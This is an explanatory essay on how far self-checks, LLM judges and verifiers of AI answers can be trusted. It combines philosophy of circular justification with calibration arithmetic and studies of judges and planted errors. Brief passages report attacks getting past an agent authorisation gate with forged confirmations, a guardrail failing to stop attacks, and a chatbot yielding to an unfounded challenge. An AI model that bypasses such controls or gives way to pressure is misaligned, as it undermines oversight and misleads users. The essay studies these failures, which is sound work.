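In the invented example of 200 questions about dates, 80% of the answers were right. The script passed 93% of the answers, of which about 84% were right, and rejected 7%, of which about 29% were right. The weighted average of those two rates is 0.93 × 0.839 + 0.07 × 0.286, which is 0.80 again. If the script had passed every answer, a pass would have left our confidence at 80%. A pass can raise our confidence only if a fail was possible and would have lowered it.

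Many checks can detect some errors but not others. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his colour vision by having someone hold up coloured cards. He looks at a card, judges it red because it looks red, and scores his vision as correct. He knows beforehand that he will score it as correct every time, so the scores can't confirm anything. But he grants that the test gives him a little evidence, because he would have noticed if the colours had seemed unstable. Someone who always saw red things as green would notice nothing and get a perfect score. Many of the self-checks that AI systems run have the same weakness, because they can expose an intermittent mistake but not one that the system makes every time.

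### Whether we may use a source before vindicating it

If we could trust a source only after showing it to be reliable, we would have to give up a great deal, as Alston (1986) points out in *Epistemic Circularity*. If you tell him there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, he can check by looking, asking somebody else to look, or examining a photograph, but each of these relies on someone's eyesight. He calls a source of belief basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on the source itself. He thinks the senses, memory and reasoning are probably all basic, in which case we could never start using them if we first had to show that they were reliable.

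Alston therefore held that we can be justified in trusting our senses if they are in fact reliable, and can even use their track record as an argument for them. He later conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could say the same, since a reliable crystal ball would also have a good record when checked against its own readings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that giving this answer was "to offer a stone instead of bread" to anyone who wants to know which sources to trust.

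Barnett uses the name "credulists" for people who sometimes allow trust in an unverified source, and challenges them with Roxanne's case. Suppose that on the first day she may believe that the tank is full. She can see that the gauge reads full, so it follows that the gauge was right that day. Ten such days give her a record without errors, which is good evidence that the gauge is reliable. Credulists who reject this conclusion have to reject one of the steps leading to it, and each looks harmless. If they reject the inference that the gauge was right, for instance, she may believe that the gauge reads full and that the tank is full, but not that the gauge is right. Barnett thinks, with some qualifications, that she goes wrong at the start, by believing a gauge she had no reason to trust.

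Barnett's position implies that when a system rereads its own answer and finds no mistakes, the rereading adds no support for the answer until we have some other reason to think that the system's rereadings are usually right. Credulists can say that if the system does catch many of its slips, a clean rereading is some reason to believe the answer, even if nobody has measured how many it catches. We treat our own second look at a column of figures this way. But few people on either side would accept a hundred clean rereadings as evidence that the system is good at rereading, since that is Roxanne's procedure.

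The two sides disagree less once someone objects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Michael Bergmann's argument that if we have a reason to doubt a source, we can't remove the doubt with beliefs from the same source, because the doubt applies to those as well. The user who said 9 gave the assistant a reason to doubt its reading of the question. Counting again under the same reading could not remove that doubt, even for someone who had been entitled to trust the assistant until then.

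Alston's argument is also much stronger for eyesight than for a fuel gauge. No one can check their senses without using their senses, but a driver can check a gauge with a dipstick, and most of an AI system's answers can be compared with something the system did not produce. Crispin Wright, one of the philosophers Titelbaum discusses, thinks we are entitled to rely on perception without evidence that it is reliable, but that Roxanne needs evidence about her gauge.

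*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a limited use of a source's own testimony to judge its reliability. It is dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable only because he says so, but we can judge him by a rich body of testimony if we do so critically. A long story has many places where it could contradict itself or something we know. For the same reason, a model's full working is more useful to a reader than a statement that it has checked its answer.

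### Asking again and sampling several answers

The simplest self-check is to ask the model to look at its answer again. The same model then states the test and produces the verdict, usually with its earlier answer in its context. Results in 2023 and 2024 were discouraging. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a classification of methods for checking language models, cites Huang and colleagues, who found that self-correction often failed without outside feedback. It also describes SelfCheck, a 2024 method in which a model writes each step of its solution a second time and compares the versions. SelfCheck's verdicts were right 66.7% of the time.

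Models now make so few mistakes on the easier tests that there is little left to correct. In Yin's experiment, the model deepseek-chat solved all 20 mathematics problems in each of three runs without any checking. When Yin had it split each problem into parts and used a program to verify the solutions, it solved 16, 15 and 13. The score depended mostly on how well the model had split up the problems, and a good verifier could not make up for a bad split.

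A second look also helps a little on some tasks. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave two small open models prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. After a bare instruction to revise, the models met 87%, and after receiving an exact list of the requirements they had missed, they met 90%. The bare instruction therefore produced about half the gain that the list did. But these requirements are written in the prompt, so a model can find them by reading more carefully. The older failures were in reasoning, and this result doesn't show that models have overcome them.

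Sampling several answers means asking the model the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree. If the assistant had answered 10 working days in seven attempts and 9 in the other three, the split would have been a useful sign that the question has two readings. Getting 10 in all ten attempts would have shown only that the model habitually counts both end dates.

Repeating a check seems to help only a little by itself. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at the same computing task. A single judgement gave the successful attempt the higher score 74.7% of the time, and averaging 16 judgements raised this to 77.4%. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of only 15 judgements would have been right about 98% of the time. The judge must therefore have made most of its mistakes repeatedly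 on the same pairs.

Looking for contradictions inside a single answer has a similar limit. Kumar and colleagues used 400 answers in which people had marked errors. A judge that could not see the source documents found 64.8% of the errors. Adding a program that looked for contradictions among an answer's own statements reduced that share to 29.9%, but it also reduced false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. The marked errors contradicted the documents, while the answers were internally consistent.

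### A copy of the model as judge

Many systems use a second copy of the model to judge an answer. The second copy starts without the reasoning that led to the answer, so it may catch an error that the first copy missed on rereading. But it is likely to misread an ambiguous question in the same way, and it often has less information.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much this missing information matters. In one example, someone asked what it usually costs to add a storey to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't answer the question. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, unsurprisingly, since the reply sounds careful. When the same judge also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

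They then gave 1,100 claims to three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest of the three. People had already labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge rejects and the share of supported claims that it accepts. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The best judge scored 0.587 without the document, and the worst scored 0.775 with it.

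The same thing happened in a test where the judge had to quote the faulty text. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for withholding the source that the answer had to respect. Opus without the source scored 0.217 on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct, while a cheaper judge with the source scored 0.336.

On summaries of news articles, a judge that had not seen the article caught 93% of the wrong sentences but also rejected 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it rejected 31% of the correct sentences but missed 16% of the wrong ones, up from about 7%. Measured only by how many errors it caught, the judge would have seemed better without the article.

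The material given to the judge also matters. A passage from an unrelated question raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9, while the right source lowered it to 7.5. Placing a correct reference summary beside the news article raised the false-alarm rate from 31% to 70%, apparently because the judge objected to true sentences that the reference summary had left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. Long sources were less useful, raising balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents only from 0.689 to 0.700.

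Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions before their runs. They tested 81 of them, and only 32 met the bar they had set. This is a reason to distrust their theory of why judges fail. It matters less for the comparison of judges with and without the document, because human labels decided the scores there.

Revising an answer to satisfy a poorly informed judge can do more harm than having no judge. In the experiment with checkable requirements, a judge that saw only the answer sent its complaints back to the model for revision, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Hiding the whole task from a judge is unusually strict, but a judge that saw the user's request without the requirements lowered the share nearly as much. A similar loss appeared on question answering, where the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. The models gave up good work because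 of a bad complaint, much as the models that Yang, Song and colleagues tested gave up right answers when a corrupted calculator contradicted them.

A judge with enough information can still be useful. Kwok and colleagues used one to choose among several attempts at the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work. For 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt from the test's public leaderboard had succeeded, so the main difficulty was recognising the successful ones. Their judge, which read the full record of each attempt, reached a success rate of 86.5%.

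### Tests that the model wrote

When a model writes tests for its own program, it specifies what to test and a computer determines whether the program passes. These tests are good at showing where the program departs from what the model intended, but they can't show that the intention was wrong, which is how the shared errors that Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune counted went unnoticed.

Yin's mathematics system shows that a better verifier does not solve this problem. The verifier passed all 42 of Yin's test cases, but it checked only the conditions that the model under test gave it. When the model gave it the wrong condition, the verifier correctly confirmed that the condition held. Yin also reports a failure in which the verifier worked on the parts of a problem but never received the final answer, which had changed when the parts were combined.

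Even a formal proof can have this weakness. Yin discusses Safe, a 2025 system that turns the steps of a model's reasoning into statements in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the rules. But a language model wrote the statement, and it may have left out a case or misrepresented the step. A reader who trusts Lean completely still has to compare the statement with the original problem.

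### Running code on the real thing

Running code differs from the checks above because the result does not depend on the model's judgment. Running it can expose wrong arithmetic, a program that crashes, or two results that should match and don't. How much else it can expose depends on the inputs the model gives it.

Kwok and colleagues describe two attempts at a task in which an agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its result. The successful agent ran the original query on the real database, waited five minutes for it to finish, and compared the output with that of its new query. The other agent created a new database to work with and never compared the two queries on the real one. Both agents produced a faster query and could report that they had run something, but only the first agent's run could have exposed a difference in results on the real database.

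Code can also test only the answers a model proposes and miss any it omits. Yin's system gave the value 2 for a problem whose full answer was 0 and 2. The program substituted 2, found that it worked, and accepted the answer. The equation *x*² = 2*x* shows why. Substituting 2 gives 4 on both sides, but nothing in that calculation would reveal 0. Substitution shows that each proposed value satisfies the condition, but not that every value satisfying the condition has been proposed. Trying more values makes the program more likely to find a missing answer, but only solving the whole equation and comparing its solutions with the proposed answers can rule one out. When Yin replaced substitution with that comparison, the program rejected the incomplete answer.

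### Records that the model cannot write

A record that someone else keeps and the model cannot change can expose mistakes in how the model interprets a request as well as in its work. If a company's payroll system had charged another employee ten days of leave for the same dates, that would show how the company counts leave. It still wouldn't show whether the user was asking about leave or about a delivery. Only the user knows that, and the assistant could have asked in one sentence.

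Yin distinguishes three things that a record can establish: that someone authorised an action, that a statement is true, or that an action took place. These are easy to confuse. A customer's confirmation of a payment shows that the customer approved it, but not that the amount was right or that the money arrived. An agent needs the bank's entry to support a report that the payment is complete.

In one of Yin's studies, a simple rule used the laboratory fields in fictional patient files to test a model's diagnoses. It flagged cases in which the model had reached a confident conclusion without enough information, for instance with no laboratory results. After adjustment, the rule caught all three such cases, including one that a human reviewer had passed, and raised no false alarms. This is weak evidence of how often the rule would work in a hospital, because there were so few cases and the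 rule was adjusted to them. But it does show that a crude rule can catch something a person misses if it uses the right record.

How well such a check works depends on how well the record is protected. Yin describes a gate that Xu and colleagues built to stop AI agents from taking unauthorised actions. The gate relies on confirmations that the platform stores outside the model's reach. In their tests, it blocked every unauthorised action when the confirmations were genuine, but 8.8% of the attacks succeeded when 10% of the confirmations were forged.

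### Grading a check by the origin of its standard

Yin's Verification Autonomy Levels are a scale based on where a check gets its standard. A check's place on the scale depends on who declares the condition it tests, whether a pass means only that the proposed answers are correct or also that none is missing, and how wide a range of cases this covers.

| Level | Where the standard comes from | What a pass guarantees |
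|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or the code | The answer obeys those rules |
| L2 | Known answers, measurements or other evidence independent of the model | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A property that a program can decide completely | No answer is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole field | No answer is missing, across that field |
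| L5 | A single check for every property | Impossible |

L5 is impossible partly because of Rice's theorem, the result in computer science that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. Claims about the world, such as medical diagnoses or news reports, can't get past L2 because no program can list everything that might bear on them.

Asking the model again, sampling several answers and using a copy of the model as judge all belong at L0. Yin also places a different language model at L0, because its errors may have the same origins, though how often they do has to be measured. Tests that the model wrote are also at L0 if the model supplied the expected results, even though a computer runs them. Recalculating an answer with a program is at L1, because it confirms the calculation but not that it was the right one to do. A laboratory measurement or a known answer is at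 L2.

A check's level does not show how accurate it is. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source software for screening a chatbot's inputs and outputs, using a model from the chatbot's own family to do the screening. Both the input screen and the output screen are at L0, but across 30 runs of each of two attacks, the input screen stopped every attack and the output screen stopped none.

The scale also needs more testing. Yin had language models grade 48 to 54 checking schemes without seeing Yin's own grades. The models agreed fairly well with one another (0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement) but less well with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). No person other than Yin has tried the scale yet. By Yin's own standard, agreement among language models shows only that the procedure gives repeatable results.

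The scheme grades a check with respect to a particular claim, a rule that is useful even to someone who ignores the levels. One check can therefore have two grades. In a system like Safe, Lean's verdict is at L4 for the claim that the theorem has a valid proof, and at L0 for the claim that the model's answer to the user's question is correct.

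## Measuring a check's error rates on known cases

Knowing where a check gets its standard does not tell us how often its verdict is wrong. To find that out, we have to try the check on known cases and count its mistakes, as a physicist does by pointing a new spectrometer at hydrogen. For a check on an AI system's answers, the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect answers that somebody has settled as right or wrong without using the check.
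2. Include right answers as well as wrong ones, because a check that rejects everything also catches every error.
3. To make a wrong case, take a right one and change a single fact.
4. Keep the cases away from whoever builds or adjusts the check, whether that is a person or a model.
5. Run the check on all the cases, and record the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.
6. Only then use the check on answers that nobody has settled.

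Changing a single fact can show why a check fails. Suppose the question about 2 to 13 March specifies that both end dates count, so 10 working days is correct. We then change the question to specify that the first day does not count, but leave the answer at 10, which is now wrong. A good check accepts 10 for the original question and rejects it for the altered one. The assistant's script accepts it for both. Since the two questions differ only in the rule about the first day, the script must be ignoring that rule. If the altered question had also moved to a month with a public holiday, we would know that the script had failed, but not why.

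When a check fails some known cases, people will naturally repair it until it passes them all. Its perfect score then shows only that the repair worked on those cases, as with Yin's rule for patient files, so measuring the repaired check's error rates requires new cases.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers are right, and known cases have shown that a check has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, and the check passes 760 of those. It also passes 60 of the 200 wrong ones. So 820 answers pass, and 760 of them are right, which is about 93%. If *r* is the share of answers that are right before the check, *f* the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate, then

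P(right | pass) = *r*(1 − *f*) / [*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*m*]

The value of a pass therefore depends on the assistant as well as on the check. The same check, with the same two error rates, gives these results for assistants of different quality:

| Right before the check | Right among answers that pass | Right among answers it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 7% |
| 80% | 93% | 22% |
| 95% | 98% | 58% |
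| 99% | 99.7% | 88% |

Among a weak assistant's answers that pass the check, one in four is still wrong. With a very good assistant, nearly nine out of ten rejections are false alarms, so discarding every rejected answer would mostly discard correct ones. Someone told only that an answer "passed verification" has none of the three numbers the formula requires.

### How many known cases are enough

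A check that catches all 20 planted errors in a trial may still miss many others. If its true miss rate were 14%, it would catch each error with probability 0.86 and all 20 with probability 0.86²⁰, which is about 5%. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 20 errors therefore rules out only miss rates above about 14%. When a check catches all *n* planted errors, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 errors without a miss, and getting it below 1% takes 299. A single miss among 20 raises the limit to nearly 22%.

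The same limits apply to the false-alarm rate, but there they depend on the number of right answers in the trial, which testers often keep small because right answers seem less interesting. The limits also assume that each case is a separate test, but twenty questions that all depend on whether the first day counts are closer to one test than to twenty.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

Developers also use checks to score a whole system, and publish the share of its answers that passed. This is usually not the share that is right. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medicine, where an imperfect screening test makes a disease look more or less common than it is. Answers that pass are either right ones that escaped a false alarm or wrong ones that the check missed, so the pass rate is *r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*m*. Solving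 for *r* gives

share right = (pass rate − miss rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

If 75% of a system's answers pass the check above, the corrected share of right answers is (0.75 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30), or 69%. The pass rate overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than about 86% of the time, because wrong answers that pass outnumber right answers that fail. Above 86%, it understates accuracy.

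The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates used to calculate it. If a check passed 6 of 20 wrong answers in a trial, its measured miss rate is 30%, but a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 54% could reasonably have produced that result. The corrected share would be 75% with a miss rate of 15%, and 56% with a miss rate of 50%. The formula can also give an answer below zero or above one, which means that the rates do not fit the answers being checked or that the sample was small. It cannot be used when the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to one, because such a check passes right and wrong answers equally often.

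### A chatbot as judge of laboratory results

Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, designed a protocol of this kind for AI judgements about laboratory work and tried it on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026 (Lavinda, 2026, *Known Good, Known Bad*). The known case was a student experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid with hydrogen peroxide. The correct data give a yield of 55.5%. Lavinda also wrote five faulty versions. One listed more product than the starting material could make, one had a melting point about 18 °C too low, one assigned an infrared signal to the wrong chemical bond, one had about a fifth of the peroxide that the reaction needs, and one listed 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres.

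Each of the six versions got its own conversation, and ChatGPT gave 18 replies in total. Lavinda first asked for the yield and a brief evaluation, and ChatGPT caught three of the five faults. It missed the shortage of peroxide and the litres error. For the litres error, it concluded that peroxide would run out first, reported a yield of 51.2% and praised the purity of the product. The arithmetic was consistent, so nothing in the reply looked wrong.

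Lavinda then wrote that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong with the results, without saying what. ChatGPT now caught both of the faults it had missed. When finally asked to go through the data line by line, it found nothing new. Although ChatGPT recognised that 2.75 litres was probably a slip, it kept the yield of 51.2% instead of changing it to the 55.5% that the corrected volume gives.

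The correct version shows that the challenge can also do harm. ChatGPT kept the right calculation throughout, but after the challenge it raised doubts about how the student had reported the results, and at the last stage it called the melting point "almost too good" for such a yield. All six replies to the challenge began by conceding that the teaching assistant was or might be right. The teaching assistant was right only in the five faulty cases, so a user who saw just those cases would conclude that challenging the model only helps.

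The numbers are too small to give error rates. Missing two faults out of five is compatible with a true miss rate from about 5% to 85%, and one run of one correct version gives almost no information about false alarms. Lavinda scored the replies alone, knowing which version each came from. Some versions also changed more than one thing, contrary to the protocol. The version with the low melting point, for example, also described the product as "pure". The experiment is more useful for showing what to record.

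### Judges of patient records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) followed the same plan in a much larger trial. It used MedAgentBench, in which AI agents look up test results and place orders in a copy of a hospital's record system. Ghafouri collected 193 records of correct work that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. He then made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Another 60 copies contained harmless changes, such as an extra zero after a decimal point, to show whether a judge reacted to errors or to any change at all. Six open models then judged every record separately.

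Ghafouri's main measure is the share of faulty records that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. This equals one minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, the same quantity that Rogan and Gladen divide by. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and scored about zero, so no correction could recover anything from their verdicts. This was inevitable for many faults, because an agent that skips a blood test may give the same final answer as one that does the test, and a judge cannot tell identical answers apart. When the judges also saw the agent's actions and the record system's responses, they flagged only 7% of the correct records. They scored 0.81 on faults that left the final answer unchanged and 0.68 on faults that changed it.

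Results from an intermediate set-up show why both error rates matter. In this set-up, judges saw the agent's actions but not the system's responses. They missed none of the 12 most dangerous faults but flagged 39% to 44% of the correct records. The judges with more information missed about 3% of the dangerous faults.

Ghafouri also ran the known cases through the benchmark's own grader, which passed all 38 records where the agent had skipped a required laboratory test, a miss rate of 100% for that kind of fault. The dosing results are weaker evidence, because scripts had written 32 of the 34 correct medication orders that Ghafouri altered, and real agents may write orders that are harder to judge.

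### Graders used in training and benchmarks

An overall figure can hide a bad failure on one kind of question. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Who Teaches Which Token?*, trained small models on science questions with a judge that scored each answer against a list of criteria. Before relying on the judge, they tested it on 578 pairs of answer and criterion, which included answers that should have passed, fluent answers to a different question, and vague answers. The judge did well on most of the test. It gave no credit to any of the 100 vague answers, rejected 92% of the fluent irrelevant ones, and agreed with the referees 87% of the time overall.

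Some criteria, however, are penalties, which deduct points for a particular mistake. The judge wrongly applied these to 39% of clean answers, mainly because it was too quick to mark something as missing. If one answer in ten really made the mistake and the judge caught every one, only 22% of its penalties would be deserved. Xu and Zhang therefore gave penalties little weight in the score and did not use them to choose which expert model should teach the student. The referee in their trial was a stronger model from another family, and a third model settled disagreements, so the trial could not detect mistakes that the judge and referee shared.

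In *Autonomous Science Bench*, Wen and Liu (2026) calibrated a different kind of check, the pass mark of a benchmark. The agents being tested choose which laboratory experiments to run on a limited budget and receive previously published results. To pass, an agent must find enough good designs and produce a model that ranks unseen designs well. Wen and Liu tested each pass mark on strategies that should fail, such as picking experiments at random or making predictions without running any. Each strategy had to fail in at least 90% of trials, most of which redrew the data at random. A reference solution, of the kind a competent scientist might write, had to pass on the released data by a margin of at least 10%.

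This exposed some pass marks that were too low. In a search for magnetic alloys, a mark of 50% would have passed a fixed rule that ignores the results of its own experiments, so the mark was raised to 60%. In another task, a simple tally of mutations still passed in 2 of 30 trials. False alarms were tolerated more, since the reference solution needed to pass in only half of the trials, and on one task it passed in exactly 6 of 12.

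Wen and Liu set the pass marks with these strategies in view, so the low pass rates partly reflect that fitting. For a set of chemical reactions, they also tested the finished marks on 24 new splits of the data, and the marks held. The calibration was sound for the released task but did not carry over to closely related ones. When the agents' starting data came from three other sets of reactions, a strategy that learned nothing from its experiments, or a prediction made without any experiments, did about as well as the reference solution.

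### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors stand in for real ones, as the calibration pulses that Weber's critics used stood in for gravitational waves, but researchers testing AI reviewers can compare planted errors directly with real ones.

The clearest comparison of planted and natural bugs is in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware designs, the code that engineers make chips from. The models reviewed versions of the same designs with either a planted bug, such as a swapped operator, or a natural bug, which a language model had made while writing the design. They missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%) and 28 of 504 natural ones (5.6%), so the planted bugs understated the miss rate by a factor of about three. *RTLReviewBench* suggests that natural bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that the model wrote to look right, while a planted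 bug changes one visible symbol. Each model saw only 42 bugs of each kind, so the difference could easily have gone unnoticed in a trial of a single model.

In this case the difference in miss rates matters less than the false alarms. The reviewers rejected 21% to 22% of correct designs in both conditions. If 80% of designs were correct, 98% of those that passed would be correct even at the higher miss rate, but so would nearly half of those the reviewers rejected. An engineer could rely on a pass from these reviewers but would have to examine every rejection.

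The gap is far larger in other comparisons. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models as reviewers of software changes. Its score, which combines the share of bugs the models found with the share of their complaints that were correct, was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. Each sample with a planted bug had only one, and it was small and familiar. Real changes can be long, and some of their faults, such as a database query that will be slow on a large table, depend on facts outside the code under review. Part of the gap therefore comes from the surrounding material rather than the bugs, so a comparison on identical designs is better evidence about the effect of planting.

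Planting can distort the false-alarm rate as well. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which inserted security flaws into code from GitHub, treats the original code as free of flaws. If it already had some, a model that correctly reported them would be charged with false alarms. Inserted code may also differ in style from the code around it, so a model can notice the insertion without understanding the flaw. The answer key can also be wrong. Errors in the key for *RTLReviewBench* made one group of bugs look much harder to catch than it was, until an audit corrected them.

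Planted errors can look natural one by one and still be unrepresentative as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 164 of 196 programs written by a language model for students' work, and rated the model's mistakes as more plausible than those of real students. Yet about two-thirds of the model's mistakes were wrong conditions or wrong boundaries, whereas 28.3% of the students' programs fitted none of the named categories. A check calibrated on the model's programs would score well on textbook mistakes but would not be tested on unusual ones.

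LLM judges have particular trouble detecting omissions. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) planted errors in reports on medical scans. The judges caught most of the invented findings but undercounted omitted findings whenever there was more than one. Ghafouri mentions a similar result for clinical notes from Fox and colleagues, whose judges noticed additions and alterations but did little better than chance on omissions. Planting errors mainly by altering words therefore tests judges mostly on the kind of error they catch best.

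A check's error rate also depends on what counts as catching an error. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges in court cases where a lawyer's submission contained a planted mistake. The mistake reached the ruling in 111 of 3,832 cases (2.9%), but the models openly corrected it in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when their instructions told them that this was their duty. The miss rate is therefore 2.9% if the models only have to keep the mistake out of the ruling, but 91% if they have to point it out. The models may also have remembered the cases from their training, so the low figure doesn't prove that they checked the court record.

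The safest known cases are a random sample of the system's real answers, each of which a person has judged right or wrong without using the check. Its errors are ones the system really makes, in roughly the proportions it makes them. Building the sample takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 20% of answers are wrong, a sample of 100 yields about 20 errors, but if 2% are wrong, it takes about 1,000 answers to find as many. Collecting the mistakes that users have reported takes less work, but it leaves out the mistakes nobody noticed, which are the ones a check is most needed for. A reasonable compromise is to plant errors to find a check's blind spots, where one clear failure is informative, and to estimate its miss rate from a sample of real answers.

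### How far a measured rate carries

Even a perfect sample covers only the set of questions it was drawn from. In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins raised a general difficulty with calibration while arguing against philosophers' use of intuitions as evidence. According to Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Cummins held that we need some other access to the right answers to calibrate a source. Once a full theory supplies those answers, he argued, we can learn nothing more from the source, so it can be calibrated "only when it is not needed".

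For checks on AI systems, part of the reply is that other access may exist but take too much work to use every time. A payroll clerk can settle 200 questions about leave, but not the 200,000 that an assistant answers in a year. We still have to justify drawing conclusions about the rest from the 200. Irikefe reports that the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, replying to Cummins, argued that known cases from part of a field can support conclusions about the rest if we also have a theory of how the instrument works. For example, Galileo tested his telescope on towers, and his opponents could object that it might behave differently when he pointed it at the sky. Someone who knows how lenses bend light can answer that objection.

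*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) examines whether neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, allow such an answer. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on them, and asks what the justification is. Test scores alone aren't enough. Training often produces many networks that do equally well on a test but behave differently in use. Also, in many fields rare events are common enough, taken together, that no test set includes a fair share of them. To know where a network will fail, we would need to see which rules it has learned, and in general nobody can.

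Duede also argues that we cannot trust a network as we trust an instrument. A thermometer or a telescope works by a physical process that does not depend on anyone understanding it, so seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on lenses without a good theory of optics. A computer simulation follows a procedure whose principles people know and can justify. A network's output is not produced by a physical process connecting it to the thing it describes, and nobody can state the principles behind its calculation. Duede concludes that trusting a network requires a new kind of justification.

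Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* argues that reliability can justify belief in an algorithm's output even if nobody can see how the algorithm works. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had argued that one outrageous mistake can destroy an algorithm's claim to reliability, however rare such mistakes are. Durán replies that this depends on the cause of the mistake. If the mistake does not recur when the algorithm runs again under the same conditions, it may be bad luck. If the conditions have changed, as when people began to wear masks in front of a face-recognition system, we should suspend our trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the system. If the method was wrong from the start, we have to replace our grounds for trusting it.

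Durán does not think a high score is enough, though. He describes a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy on its designers' data. The network had no concept of what makes someone a criminal, so only its accuracy supported it, and he considers that the wrong sort of evidence for trusting it. Besides technical performance, he wants sound scientific ideas in the design and a community that debates the results.

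The two agree that test scores don't suffice, but disagree about whether evidence from outside the network can supply the rest. *Of opaque oracles*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, agrees with Durán on the main point, using the example of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to the article, we need compelling tests of the network's reliability in a given context, and researchers we can trust to have done them properly. The protein field is unusually well equipped to run such tests. Every two years it holds a contest called CASP, in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold2 won it in 2020.

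Durán's conditions are the more useful guide for someone who has to decide today, but they depend on someone noticing when a condition has changed. In his example, NarxCare, software that scores patients for signs of drug misuse, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Until then, nobody had thought of "the patient has no pets on medication" as a condition of its reliability. The case illustrates Duede's point, and it is a good reason to vary the known cases as much as possible and to investigate each surprising failure, even when the overall error rate is fine.

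The argument applies differently to the two kinds of check an assistant is likely to use. A short date script is like Duede's simulations, because anyone who reads code can see its rule. Reading the rule and testing a dozen edge cases (a start on a Sunday, a range of one day, a public holiday) supports conclusions about thousands of other dates. A language model acting as judge has no such rule to read, so its measured error rates apply only to questions like those in the trial. If the assistant moves from questions about leave to questions about delivery contracts, it only has to recheck the script's counting rule, but it has to test the judge on a new set of known cases.

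## Adding a second check that fails for different reasons

Collecting known cases takes work, and few people will do it for a check that an assistant just wrote. Adding a second check is quicker. If it works differently from the first, agreement between the two can be strong evidence even if neither is calibrated. But two checks with the same weakness will agree just as readily on wrong answers.

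### The argument from agreement

Cells contain small dots called dense bodies. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the same pattern of dots appears under ordinary, fluorescence, electron and acoustic microscopes, which work with light, electrons or sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if such different physical systems produced the same pattern by mistake. A fault that puts a false dot in an image made with light would not be expected to put one at the same spot in an image made with sound.

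This reasoning avoids Collins's circle because it does not assume that any one microscope is reliable. A biologist who distrusts both the electron microscope and the fluorescence microscope still has to explain why they agree, and the simplest explanation is that the dots are real.

The philosopher Sylvia Culp used the same idea against what she called data-technique circles, another name for Collins's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* distinguishes two ways in which methods can be independent. They may use different physical processes, or scientists may interpret their results with different theoretical assumptions. Culp's example, DNA sequencing, has both kinds. One classic technique breaks a DNA strand chemically at particular letters of the genetic code, while another copies the strand with an enzyme and stops at particular letters. When the two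 give the same sequence, their agreement supports the sequence and both techniques.

Two checks are less likely to agree by chance when there are more possible answers. Two techniques that make unrelated mistakes will hardly ever give the same wrong sequence of several hundred letters. But two checks that only pass or reject an answer will agree half the time if each decides by tossing a coin. Two scripts that both print 10 for the number of working days fall in between, since anyone counting two working weeks is likely to get 9, 10 or 11. If the scripts also listed the same dates, that would be better evidence that both had counted correctly, but no evidence that the user wanted both end dates included.

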